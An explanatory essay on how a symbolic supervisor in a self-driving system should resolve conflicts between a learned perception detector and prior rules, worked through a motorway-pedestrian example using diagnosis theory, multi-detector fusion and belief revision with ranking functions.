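# How a symbolic supervisor should arbitrate when learned perception contradicts prior knowledge

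## What the supervisor, the detector and the rule are, and how they come to disagree

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic programs, which apply explicit statements such as logical rules. Neural networks are good at turning raw data, such as camera pixels, into labels, while symbolic programs are good at following written rules, which people can read and edit. Researchers have combined the two in many ways, but *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) counts a system as neurosymbolic only if its symbolic part constrains, checks or otherwise takes part in the network's training or use.

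In one arrangement, a symbolic checker, called the supervisor, oversees a learned perception model, called the detector. The detector turns sensor data into labels with confidence scores. Each output is a report, meaning a statement that may be true or false. The supervisor compares reports with rules, which are prior knowledge in symbolic form, and decides what the system treats as true and what it does. A hard rule has no exceptions, while a default holds unless something defeats it. A conflict occurs when a set of reports and rules cannot all be true. The supervisor may respond with a veto, rejecting a report because it breaks a rule.

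Engineers add a supervisor because nothing built into a detector makes its outputs obey rules. A neural network computes probabilities over possible outputs, and Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, point out that some of those outputs can violate known constraints. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, measured how often this happened with six video models of the time. They wrote 243 logical rules for the 41 labels of a driving dataset, and more than 90% of the models' predictions broke at least one. Some of these violations are less alarming than the figure suggests, because one rule requires every detected object to have at least one label for what it is, and a prediction breaks that rule when the model's confidence is too low to assign any label.

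*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) implements this arrangement in a driving simulator. The detector judges whether a traffic light is red. The supervisor is a logic program that reasons from the movement of other vehicles: if a group of them is driving across the junction in front of the car, the light facing the car is presumably red. When the two disagreed, the system always used the logic program's conclusion, although that program's accuracy was around 95% at best and as low as 70%. The supervisor was also not fully independent of learned perception, because learned models supplied the positions and movements of the other vehicles. The method assumes that the group behaviour these models detect is real.

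The rules can also apply at a later stage, further from the sensors. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a runtime for self-driving systems, an agent first compares camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) to remove false detections and restore missing ones. A rule-based verifier then checks the car's planned path against the corrected scene.

### The running example: a pedestrian on the motorway

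A car is driving itself along an English motorway. Its supervisor has a rule that no pedestrians are on the carriageway, the part of the road where traffic normally runs. The camera detector reports a pedestrian on the carriageway ahead. The car also has a second sensor, which might be a lidar, with its own detector.

An encounter is one occasion when the car approaches a stretch of carriageway and examines it with its sensors. The figures below are illustrative and were not measured on a real vehicle.

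| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Encounters in which a pedestrian is present | 1 in 100,000 |
| Probability that the camera reports a pedestrian who is there | 0.95 |
| Probability that the camera reports a pedestrian who is not there | 0.001 |
| Probability that the second sensor reports a pedestrian who is there | 0.90 |
| Probability that the second sensor reports a pedestrian who is not there | 0.01 |

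The four sensor figures are rates over many encounters. They are different from the confidence score that a detector attaches to a single report.

### What a contradiction means for different kinds of rule

A supervisor may store all its rules in the same notation, but the rules come from different sources, and what it means for a report to contradict a rule depends on that rule's source.

Physical laws allow the fewest exceptions. Suppose the detector reports the same pedestrian at two points ten metres apart within a tenth of a second. The pedestrian would have to move at 100 metres per second, so something in the reports is wrong. The label may still be correct, because the detector may have confused two people or the clock that timestamps the images may be off. To apply the law, the supervisor has to make assumptions about timing and calibration, which can be wrong even though the law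 holds.

A rule can follow from the definitions of words. If "carriageway" and "hard shoulder" (the strip beside the carriageway for emergency stops) name separate parts of the road, no point can be in both. A detector that applies both labels to one point has made a mistake whatever the road looks like, but we can't tell from the definition which label is wrong. Of the 243 rules that Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote, 214 are like this one and forbid a pair of labels from occurring together, such as "red" and "green" for the same traffic light.

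Regulations prescribe what should happen, so when a pedestrian walks onto a motorway, "pedestrians must not be here" and "a pedestrian is here" can both be true. The two conflict only if somebody has rewritten the first as "there are no pedestrians here". Giunchiglia and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out rules such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real pedestrians do not always comply. Expressing that rule properly would require a richer logic, with operators for obligation or possibility.

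A statistical regularity describes what usually happens, so a report that contradicts one may still be true. How much the regularity should count against the report depends on how rare the reported event is and how often the detector errs, so the example needs figures for both.

It can be hard to tell from a finished rule whether it is a definition or just a regularity in the data. *ROAD-R* kept a hard rule only if it held for every human-checked label in its dataset of 22 videos, each about eight minutes long. One rule that passed says that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. It looks like a definition, but a deer would break it, and it passed because the label set has no animals. The same test rejected a good definition, that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some of the human annotations contained errors.

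The motorway rule is also a mixture. It begins as a regulation in the official British guide for road users, where *Highway Code Rule 253* bars pedestrians from motorways. It is useful for judging a camera's report because of a regularity: most people obey it. If an engineer enters it as a hard rule, the supervisor will treat it like a law of physics.

### Four explanations of a conflict

When the camera reports a pedestrian and the rule excludes one, logic establishes only that something is wrong. There are four possible explanations, and more than one can apply at once.

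The detector's report may be false because the camera picked up a reflection, or a picture of a person on the back of a lorry. Rain, sensor noise and a worn lens make such errors more likely. A report of "a pedestrian on the carriageway" may also be right about the pedestrian but wrong about the location, if the person is standing safely on a bridge or behind the barrier.

The rule may be false or have an exception. Belle and Marcus say that purely logical AI was held back partly by the difficulty of asserting that any logical statement is categorically true. For example, *The Motorways Traffic (England and Wales) Regulations 1982* allow people to be on foot on a motorway after an accident, in an emergency or when a vehicle has broken down. They also allow police and traffic officers, ambulance and fire crews, and workers who repair the road or remove vehicles from it. An engineer who copied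 the Highway Code's one-line ban on pedestrians would therefore write a stricter rule than the law.

These exceptions matter because pedestrians do end up on motorways, which the rule excludes, and some are killed there. The British government's factsheet *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025) reports that 5% of the 1,906 pedestrian deaths between 2020 and 2024 happened on motorways, or roughly 95 in five years. The figure counts only deaths, so it doesn't show how often a car will meet a pedestrian on a motorway.

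A detector's label and the symbol in a rule may mean different things, even if both are spelled "pedestrian". The label means whatever the detector's training made it respond to, while the symbol means what the rule's writer had in mind. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of the field's two major challenges, alongside the amount of computation required. It argues that a proof about a system's behaviour covers what the user wanted only if the formal rule captures the user's requirement and the model uses the symbols with their intended meaning. Otherwise, a system can provably obey its rules and still do the wrong thing.

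On the motorway, the mismatch can arise over who counts as a pedestrian. The casualty factsheet includes anyone outside a vehicle, whether moving or not. If a dataset reserves the label for people travelling on foot, it is unclear how a detector should label a driver crouching beside a wheel. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes nuScenes as one of the most widely used driving datasets, yet its detection task has no class for animals or debris. A detector with only the classes in that task has to leave a deer unreported or give it a label that does not fit.

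The place can cause the same trouble. One of the models Kimbrell and colleagues used divides the view from above into vehicles, drivable area, lane markings and everything else. In English law the hard shoulder is not part of the carriageway, but it can bear a vehicle's weight, so a detector might well mark it as drivable. A supervisor that treats "drivable area" as "carriageway" would then find a conflict whenever a stranded driver waits on the hard shoulder. The detector would have reported the scene correctly and the rule as its author meant it would still hold, so the fault would lie in treating the two terms as equivalent.

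Numbers must also have a shared meaning. Marra and colleagues describe a network that receives 0.7 and 0.2 as probabilities. If the events are independent, the probability of both is the product, 0.14, but an ordinary network won't necessarily compute this. Keeping its output between 0 and 1 does not make that output a probability. Similarly, a supervisor should not assume that a detector's confidence score is a probability when weighing it against other information.

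Such mismatches can persist for a long time because they don't necessarily hurt performance. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. Its network can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, and the car will still stop every time. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

Finally, the world may have changed since somebody wrote the rule. Unlike a rule whose author overlooked an exception, this one was once correct. Until June 2018, a supervisor could reasonably have had a rule that learner drivers do not use English motorways. Since then, *The Motorways Traffic (England and Wales) Regulations 1982* have let learners drive there with an approved instructor in a car with dual controls. From 2005 onwards, the government also adapted these regulations for stretches of motorway with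 an "actively managed" hard shoulder, which operators can open to traffic. A rule about where vehicles drive on those stretches may be correct only at certain times of day.

The text of a regulation can also change without changing what is allowed on the road. *The Motorways Traffic (England and Wales) Regulations 1982* originally had a regulation 13 that restricted pedestrians to the hard shoulder, with a few exceptions. The government removed it in 1992, but pedestrians are still barred from motorways outside the permitted cases. If a supervisor's rule cites regulation 13, the reference is out of date but the ban still applies.

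### Two errors, and why no fixed winner avoids both

The supervisor can make two kinds of error. If it accepts a false report, the car brakes hard on a fast road when nobody is there and endangers the traffic behind it. If it rejects a true report, which is called a false veto, the car in the example drives on towards a person. The person on the carriageway is an anomaly, meaning a real event that, according to a rule, cannot or does not normally happen. Only reports of anomalies can be falsely vetoed, because the supervisor has no grounds to veto a true report that breaks no rule. If the camera misses a pedestrian altogether, there is no report and therefore no conflict to arbitrate.

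The simplest policy is always to trust the sensor. It corresponds to the success postulate in formal theories of belief revision, which requires that new information always be believed. The policy never produces a false veto, but it accepts every false detection of a pedestrian. It also makes the rule pointless, because even a better rule would not change any decision.

If the supervisor always trusts the rule, phantom pedestrians no longer cause braking, but the supervisor also rejects every report of a real pedestrian on the carriageway, which is a false veto. Even a camera that detected every real pedestrian would not prevent this, because the policy ignores how reliable the camera is. It also ignores whether the second sensor agrees.

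For some rules, it is reasonable for the same side to win every disagreement. A supervisor loses little by always siding with a sound definition, provided the labels mean what the definition assumes. The motorway rule is not that kind of rule. Marra and colleagues frame the general question as what knowledge to encode, how strongly to enforce it and under which assumptions. In Kimbrell and colleagues' system, the logic overrode perception in every disagreement, but even they suggest other responses for future systems: warning the driver with an explanation, proposing a different action, or having the perception model look at the area again.

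## Finding out which part is wrong

When an electronic circuit gives a wrong output, any of several parts may be broken. Consistency-based diagnosis, a method developed in the 1980s, lists the combinations of faults that could account for the output before anyone removes a part. A supervisor can treat a conflict the same way, working out what might be wrong before it rejects a report or sets a rule aside.

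### Listing the possible faults

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gave the method a general logical form. An engineer lists the components of a system and describes how each behaves when it is not "abnormal". Diagnosis starts by assuming that every component is normal. If this contradicts the observations, at least one of the assumptions must be false. A diagnosis is a set of components that removes the contradiction when they are assumed abnormal and all the others normal. No smaller subset of it would be enough.

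In the motorway example, the components are the camera, the second sensor (each together with its detector) and the rule. The description needs one statement for each:

- If the camera is working, it reports a pedestrian on the carriageway exactly when one is there.
- If the second sensor is working, it does the same.
- If the rule holds on this stretch of road at this moment, there is no pedestrian on the carriageway.

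The observation is only that the camera reports a pedestrian. If an engineer enters the pedestrian's presence as a fact, the supervisor can treat only the rule as wrong. If the engineer enters the rule without an assumption of normality, the supervisor can treat only the sensors as wrong. If the engineer makes both mistakes, there is no diagnosis, because Reiter proved that one exists only if the description and the observations are consistent after every assumption of normality is removed.

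To find the diagnoses, Reiter first looks for sets of components that cannot all be normal. Every diagnosis must contain at least one member of each of these sets. The table shows the result for three situations.

| Reports | Components that cannot all be normal | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera reports a pedestrian, second sensor not yet consulted | {camera, rule} | {camera} or {rule} |
| Both report a pedestrian | {camera, rule} and {second sensor, rule} | {rule} or {camera, second sensor} |
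| Camera reports a pedestrian, second sensor reports none | {camera, rule} and {camera, second sensor} | {camera} or {rule, second sensor} |

In the bottom row, {rule, second sensor} means that somebody is on the carriageway and the second sensor has missed them. With three components we can find these sets by hand. Reiter gave a search algorithm for larger systems, but it could miss some diagnoses. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected it in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*.

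A minimal diagnosis need not have the fewest faults, and *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) accordingly distinguishes "minimal" from "minimum". When both sensors report a pedestrian, {camera, second sensor} is minimal even though {rule} is smaller. Reiter kept the larger diagnoses, but noted that people usually think single faults more likely because components tend to fail independently. Preferring single faults would be a poor guide on the motorway. If the sensors err independently, both will report an absent pedestrian in 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, of the encounters in which nobody is there. A pedestrian is present in 1 in 100,000 encounters, so the double sensor fault is about as common as the single fault in the rule.

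The engineer also has to list in advance every part that might fail, because Reiter's theory works from a fixed list. It cannot find an accidental connection between two wires if that connection isn't listed. A mismatch of meaning can go undetected in the same way. Suppose both detectors rely on a map that wrongly counts the hard shoulder as carriageway. If the map has its own assumption, then {map} is a third diagnosis when both sensors report a pedestrian. Otherwise, the supervisor will look for the fault only among parts that may be working perfectly.

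### Choosing the next observation

A further observation helps if the remaining diagnoses imply different results. When only the camera has reported, {camera} implies that the second sensor should report nothing, while {rule} implies that it should report a pedestrian. Reiter proved that a result that contradicts a diagnosis eliminates it. A larger diagnosis that contains the eliminated one may replace it. In the table, {camera, second sensor} replaces {camera} when the second sensor also reports a pedestrian.

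Another frame from the same camera is less useful. Reiter's basic description covers only how normal components behave, so it allows a faulty camera to repeat its mistake or not. A second report of a pedestrian therefore doesn't rule out any explanation, but an empty second frame counts against the camera, provided the person had no time to leave.

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program that chooses which measurement to make next. The program gives each diagnosis a probability *p* and computes the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the diagnoses are equally likely and close to zero when one is almost certain. For each possible measurement, it calculates the expected entropy once the result is known, and it picks the measurement for which this is lowest.

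One example is a circuit of three multipliers and two adders, each with a 1% chance of being broken. One output is 10 when it should be 12, and the other is correct. The two leading diagnoses are a broken adder and a broken multiplier, each with a probability of about 0.48. The wire between those two parts should carry 6 if the adder is broken and 4 if the multiplier is. Measuring this wire scores 0.28 on a scale from 0 (perfect information) to 1 (no information), while the other unmeasured points score 0.94 or higher.

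The wire carries 6, which raises the probability that the adder is broken to 94%, but the adder is fine. De Kleer and Williams deliberately chose an unusual case in which two other parts are faulty and their effects cancel out at the output that looks correct. The program needed two more measurements to find the faults.

Some of the method's assumptions do not hold for a moving car. It assumes that every measurement takes the same time and effort, but a car that waits for another observation has less distance left to brake. It also excludes intermittent faults, but a falsely detected pedestrian may well appear in one frame and vanish in the next, so a supervisor would need an assumption about each report as well as each sensor.

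A machine that can move can also choose where to look from. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* with a space robot that navigates by camera near an asteroid. For each possible fault, such as a damaged sensor or a poorly lit scene, their method predicts the results of simple checks, such as how many distinctive points the camera can find in an image. The robot then turns in the direction that makes these predictions differ most, with a penalty for straying from its planned path. It identified the faults correctly in the demonstration. The method assumes only one fault at a time, so in the motorway example it would exclude {camera, second sensor} from the start.

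One natural check is to compare sensors with each other. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) does this with a "diagnostic graph" that links modules to tests of their outputs, such as whether lidar and camera find the same obstacles. But *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) points out that faulty modules can agree with each other, and that different sets of faults can produce identical test results. For example, both sensors may report a pedestrian whether the rule is wrong or the camera and second sensor are both wrong. To tell these cases apart, the supervisor needs other evidence, such as whether vehicles ahead are swerving.

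Rain gauges are a real example of faulty sensors that agree. A blocked gauge reads zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so operators compare each gauge with its neighbours. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, tested four existing methods on data from weather networks in Oklahoma and Africa, with simulated blockages. The methods detected scattered blockages well but struggled with large clusters, which a dust storm might cause. Tematelewo then combined consistency-based diagnosis with statistical models of the whole network, and two of the resulting methods detected clusters better than the existing ones. Heavy rain might likewise disturb a camera and a lidar at once, which would make joint false reports more frequent than the 1 in 100,000 calculated above.

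### Diagnosing several detectors at run time

*Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to several detectors that label the same objects. It focuses on conditions unlike those the detectors were trained in, where mistakes become more common. Learned rules can flag likely mistakes, but a system that discards every flagged prediction also loses some correct ones. The researchers hypothesized that other detectors could make up for part of that loss.

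Their system is a logic program with error rules of the form "if detector *i* labels an object as class *c*, and a certain warning sign is present, then the prediction is an error." One possible warning sign is a box whose area is far from the average for its class. The researchers learn the error rules for each detector separately, from its training data.

The program also contains acceptance atoms of the form *accept(i, c)*, which mean that the program accepts detector *i*'s predictions of class *c*. An object receives a label if a detector accepted for that label predicts it and no error rule flags the prediction. Domain rules prohibit an object from having two conflicting labels.

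The program chooses which acceptance atoms to make true so that it keeps as many labels as possible while the rate of broken domain rules stays within a threshold, δ. Leiva and colleagues reason that keeping the most labels also means suspecting the fewest errors, since the detectors are presumably well trained. This resembles Reiter's preference for minimal diagnoses, except that Reiter's method looks for minimal sets of components, while this one counts predictions. Giving up a detector's label for a common class therefore counts more against a choice than giving up its label for a rare one.

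Suppose a detector trained in rain labels an object "vehicle" and another trained in fog labels it "pedestrian". If the program accepts both labels, it breaks a domain rule and uses up some of its allowance. If it stops accepting "pedestrian" from the fog detector, it removes the contradiction but also loses all that detector's other pedestrian labels.

Leiva and colleagues solve the problem in two ways. The exact way is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. The variable *A(c, ω)* is 1 if object *ω* receives class *c*, and the program maximises the sum of these variables. For each pair of conflicting classes it includes the constraint

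*A(c, ω) + A(c′, ω) − 1 ≤ Con(ω, c, c′)*

The left side equals 1 only when the object has both labels, and the conflict variable *Con* must then also be 1. Another constraint limits the total of the conflict variables. Others remove the predictions of any excluded combination of detector and class, and allow a label only if a remaining prediction supports it. Every object must also keep at least one label, so the program can't infer that an object was never there.

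The faster way is a greedy search that starts with no predictions and goes through every combination of detector and class. For each one, it tries the error rules at several levels of strictness and keeps the version that adds the most predictions without exceeding δ. It never removes anything it has added, so it can miss the best overall choice. If an object still has several labels at the end, a tie-breaker picks the one with the highest confidence score.

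The test used simulated aerial images of a city, with four classes: pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction. Leiva and colleagues trained six detectors, one each for rain, snow, fog, falling leaves, dust and clear weather. They ran the detectors on 15 test sets that mixed these conditions at various strengths. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported labels that are right) with recall (the share of real objects found and labeled correctly).

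The integer program beat the best single detector on all 15 sets, with average relative gains of about 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy. The average F1 score rose from about 0.42 to 0.47, and on the hardest set from 0.18 to 0.21, so the system still made many mistakes. The greedy search did worse than the best single detector on four of the sets. δ usually worked best between 0.1 and 0.3, and the researchers seem to have found the best values by trying different ones on the test sets. A deployed system would have to set δ without knowing the right answers.

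The test also left out phantom detections, such as a pedestrian who isn't there, which matter on the motorway. To decide which predictions referred to the same object, Leiva and colleagues matched the detectors' boxes to the objects really present in each image, so a box drawn around nothing never entered the diagnosis. The experiment therefore measured only how well the method chooses between labels for a real object.

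### When someone attacks the detectors

*Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma et al., August 2026) extended the method in two directions. The original error rules relied on hand-written warning signs, some of which require a map of the scene. The new rules use each detector's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input. For each detector and class, the researchers group the training embeddings around three typical examples. They then train a classifier that uses a new embedding's distances to these examples to estimate how likely the label is to be wrong. On the test sets where they compared the two sets of rules, the F1 scores were within 0.002 of each other.

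However, the two kinds of rule flag very different predictions. On one test set, both flagged the same 405 detections, while the embedding rules alone flagged another 3,347 and the hand-written rules alone flagged another 4,921. Combining them did not improve the results, because the combined filter also threw out correct predictions.

The other addition was a simulated attack. For each object, with probability *p*, the attacker picks three of the six detectors and makes them all report the same wrong class. This is meant to defeat voting, which chooses the most common label. With *p* at 0.9, the integer program had an average F1 score of 0.42, compared with 0.35 for the best form of voting. Leiva and colleagues attribute the advantage to choosing predictions by consistency instead of by counting votes. The error rules also matter, because the attack changes a detector's label but does not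 appear to change the embedding, so the two no longer match. An attacker who altered the scene itself might change both, which the experiment did not test.

Without an attack, voting did as well as the integer program, with an average F1 score of 0.64 against 0.63. The best single detector averaged 0.55. This makes the 2025 gains somewhat harder to interpret, because the voting method in that study performed badly and so made the diagnosis look much better than the alternatives. With newer detectors and a better voting method, having several detectors accounts for the whole improvement on clean data.

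A second dataset was closer to the motorway example, with one detector for colour images and one for infrared. The two almost never disagreed about an object's class, so the method had little to resolve. It tied with voting at 0.672, slightly below the infrared detector alone at 0.680. Under attack, the method again beat voting, but by a smaller margin than with six detectors.

Speed could be an obstacle in a vehicle. On the weather test sets, which contained between about 1,300 and 6,700 detected objects, the greedy search took 2 to 20 seconds per set and the integer program more than four minutes. The main test excluded phantom detections, which the researchers again removed beforehand using the correct answers. They list detecting phantoms automatically as future work.

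### Letting the rule be at fault

In both studies, the program can stop relying on a detector but not on a domain rule. The threshold δ allows some rule violations, but the program never treats a rule as wrong. This is reasonable because the rules in these studies are definitions.

Leaving the motorway rule without an assumption attached would be dangerous, because the rule could then never be diagnosed as wrong. If the camera and a second sensor both report a pedestrian, the only diagnosis is {camera, second sensor}, meaning that both are wrong. Any further sensor that reports the pedestrian is added to the diagnosis. Acceptance atoms could make this worse, because the program might remove the contradiction by no longer accepting "pedestrian" from the camera at all, and so lose correct reports from other roads in the same batch of images.

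De Kleer and Williams describe two tasks that use the same reasoning. In troubleshooting, people presume the model is right and look for broken parts. In forming a scientific theory, they presume the thing they are studying is right and look for errors in the model. A supervisor cannot determine in advance which task it faces. Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive AI*, say neurosymbolic systems can use symbolic knowledge and perception models to find errors in each other, but the systems Leiva and colleagues built look for errors only in perception.

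To make a rule a possible fault, an engineer would first give it an assumption, as in the table above. The logic allows this, and de Kleer and Williams explicitly allow assumptions about hypotheses and defaults as well as physical parts. Belief revision, the theory of how beliefs should change when new information contradicts them, has similar tools. Its "kernel" methods, according to the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), assign blame by making targeted cuts that remove an inconsistency and preserve important beliefs. Such a cut can remove a rule, since a rule is also a belief.

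The assumption that a rule holds should cover only one stretch of road at one moment. A stranded driver can then make that assumption false while the rule remains useful a mile further on. If a single assumption covered the whole journey, the same driver would disable the rule for the rest of the trip.

Leiva and colleagues' objective would also have to change. Their program maximizes the number of labels it keeps, and setting a rule aside never lowers that number. If it could discard rules freely, it would drop any rule that prevented it from keeping more labels. The objective therefore needs a penalty for each rule set aside, which should be large for a sound definition and smaller for a regularity with known exceptions.

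The supervisor would also need evidence about whether the rule itself holds. Reiter's logic lets an engineer list the ways a component can fail. For the motorway rule, the list might include an accident, a breakdown and roadworks, and the supervisor could then look for a stopped vehicle or a row of cones. If it treated the list as complete, though, it would reject a true report of someone who had wandered onto the road, because it would take the absence of a stopped vehicle as proof that the rule held.

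Engineers can look for some faulty rules before the car is on the road. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a planner that searches for "contradictory stories", sequences of possible actions that begin in a consistent state and end in a contradiction. Such a story reveals a mistake in the model, which may be a missing precondition for an action or an overly strong constraint. For the motorway rule, one such story could be that a car breaks down in the middle lane and the driver gets out.

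## Deciding whether to believe the report

Diagnosis often leaves more than one possible fault, and the supervisor still has to decide whether to believe that someone is on the carriageway. Belief revision offers several ways to make that decision. Its standard form, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

### How AGM revision works

AGM represents what the supervisor believes as a belief set, *K*, which contains every sentence that follows logically from its members. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, describe three ways to change a belief set by a sentence *α*:

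- Expansion, *K* + *α*, adds *α* and everything that then follows, and removes nothing. If *α* contradicts *K*, every sentence follows, so the result is useless.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *α*, removes *α* and whatever else must go so that *α* no longer follows.
- Revision, *K* ∗ *α*, adds *α* and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

We can build revision from the other two operations by removing the belief that *α* is false, written ¬*α*, and then adding *α*. In symbols, *K* ∗ *α* = (*K* ÷ ¬*α*) + *α*. AGM sets conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable revision should meet, but it does not prescribe a particular revision. The table lists the six basic postulates, where Cn(*X*) is everything that follows from *X*.

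| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *α* = Cn(*K* ∗ *α*) | The result contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | *α* ∈ *K* ∗ *α* | The supervisor believes the new information |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *α* ⊆ *K* + *α* | Revision adds nothing that expansion would not add |
| Vacuity | If ¬*α* ∉ *K*, then *K* + *α* ⊆ *K* ∗ *α* | If the information contradicts no belief, the supervisor adds it and gives nothing up |
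| Consistency | If *α* is consistent, so is *K* ∗ *α* | Consistent information leads to consistent beliefs |
| Extensionality | If *α* and *β* are equivalent, *K* ∗ *α* = *K* ∗ *β* | The wording of the information makes no difference |

Two further postulates limit how revisions by related sentences can differ. For example, if the supervisor would believe a claim whether it learned *α* or *β*, it must also believe that claim after learning only that at least one of them is true.

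The postulates don't determine which old beliefs to give up. Suppose the supervisor believes that nobody is on a motorway carriageway unless there has been an incident, and also that there has been no incident here. If it revises by "there is a pedestrian on the carriageway", it has to give up at least one of those beliefs. AGM ranks beliefs by entrenchment, and the supervisor gives up the less entrenched ones first. If the general belief is more entrenched, the supervisor concludes that there has been an incident. If the belief about this stretch of road is more entrenched, it concludes that people sometimes walk on motorways even when there has been no incident. *From Doyle to AGM* points out that the theory offers little guidance on where this ranking should come from, so an engineer has to supply it.

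An equivalent description uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The supervisor orders the worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. To revise by *α*, it picks the most plausible of the worlds where *α* is true.

### Why the latest report always wins

Entrenchment determines which old beliefs the supervisor gives up to accommodate a report, but not whether it accepts the report. Under the success postulate, the supervisor must believe that the pedestrian is there, however firmly it believed that the road was empty.

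If the supervisor revises its beliefs by the content of each report, it always believes the latest one. Suppose the camera reports a pedestrian in two frames and an empty road in the third. The supervisor then believes the road is empty, despite the two earlier reports, and a fourth frame could reverse this again.

*Belief Revision* (Friedman and Halpern, 1996) describes a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. The scientist drops a heavy book and a light one from the tower of Pisa, and they land together. A real scientist would repeat the experiment before giving up the belief. Friedman and Halpern also question the assumption that learning something you already believe changes nothing. It may leave the belief set unchanged, but it can make the belief harder to dislodge later. A supervisor that stores only a belief set cannot record this added resistance to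 revision.

The success postulate is reasonable under Gärdenfors's interpretation, in which an agent revises by *α* only once it has accepted *α* as true. Success then holds almost by definition. But a supervisor that follows this interpretation has to decide whether to believe the camera before it applies AGM, and the postulates don't cover that decision.

### When the world has changed

Revision assumes that the world has stayed the same and the supervisor's description of it was wrong. If somebody steps onto the carriageway as the car approaches, the description was right but is now out of date. Theorists of belief change call this second case update. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) explains the standard version, developed by Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon. For each state of the world that it considers possible, the supervisor finds the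 most plausible change that would make the report true. The resulting states are the ones it then considers possible.

The difference can affect how many people on the road the supervisor should allow for. Suppose a car with a driver and one passenger has broken down, and the supervisor has recorded that exactly one of them has got out, but not which. It then accepts a report that the driver is on the road. If the scene has not changed since the earlier record, the driver was the one who got out, so the passenger is still inside. If the driver has only just got out, the passenger may have left first, and both may now be on the road.

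An observation can also correct a belief about an earlier moment. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2014) describes an agent that dips what it believes to be litmus paper into a liquid. The paper should turn red or blue, but it stays white. If the agent revises only its current beliefs, it may conclude that it is holding white litmus paper, which is impossible after the dip. It should conclude instead that the paper was never litmus. Similarly, if the supervisor believes a report of a pedestrian in the middle lane, it should also conclude that the previous, empty frame missed them, because nobody can run there from the verge in a tenth of a second.

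Standard update keeps the success postulate, so a supervisor that switches from revision to update still believes every false report.

### Taking in the report as a report

In *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* (1998), Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern distinguish between observing something and its being true. In the motorway example, the supervisor observes only that the camera reported a pedestrian. It can be certain of that and still doubt that a pedestrian is there. Whether it comes to believe one is there depends on how implausible a pedestrian was before the report, and on how implausible such a report would be with nobody there.

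A report can even be evidence for something other than what it says. In one of their examples, a market researcher asks the same person about their salary several times and expects the answers to be exaggerated. Answers of $60,000 and then $70,000 lead the researcher to believe that the salary is $50,000, a figure the person never gave. Similarly, if a camera on a British motorway is known to place people one lane too far to the right, a report of somebody in the left-hand lane is evidence of a person on the hard shoulder, which is on the left in Britain.

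Boutilier and colleagues compare implausibilities without exact probabilities by using ranking functions, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. A ranking function, *κ*, gives each possible world a whole number that measures how strongly the supervisor disbelieves it. The most plausible worlds have rank 0, and an impossible world has rank ∞. A sentence has the rank of the most plausible world in which it is true. The supervisor believes a sentence if its denial has a rank above 0.

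A rank of *n* means a probability of very roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. In the motorway example, "there is a pedestrian" starts at rank 5 (1 in 100,000). A false report has rank 3 from the camera (1 in 1,000) and rank 2 from the second sensor (1 in 100). Both sensors usually report a pedestrian who is there, so a true report has rank 0.

When a report arrives, the new rank of a world *w* is

*κ*(*w*) + *κ*(report given *w*) − *m*

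where *m* is the smallest value of the sum of the first two terms in any world. Subtracting it brings the most plausible world back to 0. The table leaves out this subtraction so that the running totals are easier to follow.

| Reports so far | Total for "pedestrian" | Total for "nobody there" | What the supervisor believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Nobody is there |
| Camera reports a pedestrian | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 | Nobody is there |
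| Second sensor also reports one | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 | Neither |

After the camera's report, the supervisor still believes that the road is empty, but by a margin of 2 instead of 5. The second sensor's report removes that margin. Without the camera's report, the totals would have been 5 against 2, and the supervisor would still have believed that the road was empty. The camera's report therefore mattered even though the supervisor did not believe it at the time. The order of the two reports makes no difference.

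AGM doesn't provide this kind of memory. Its postulates constrain the new belief set but don't fix a new plausibility order, so they don't determine how to handle the next surprise. *Ranking Theory* presents ranking functions as a solution to the problem of repeated revisions. But ranking functions are coarse because they use whole numbers, and the same calculation in probabilities can separate cases that they leave tied.

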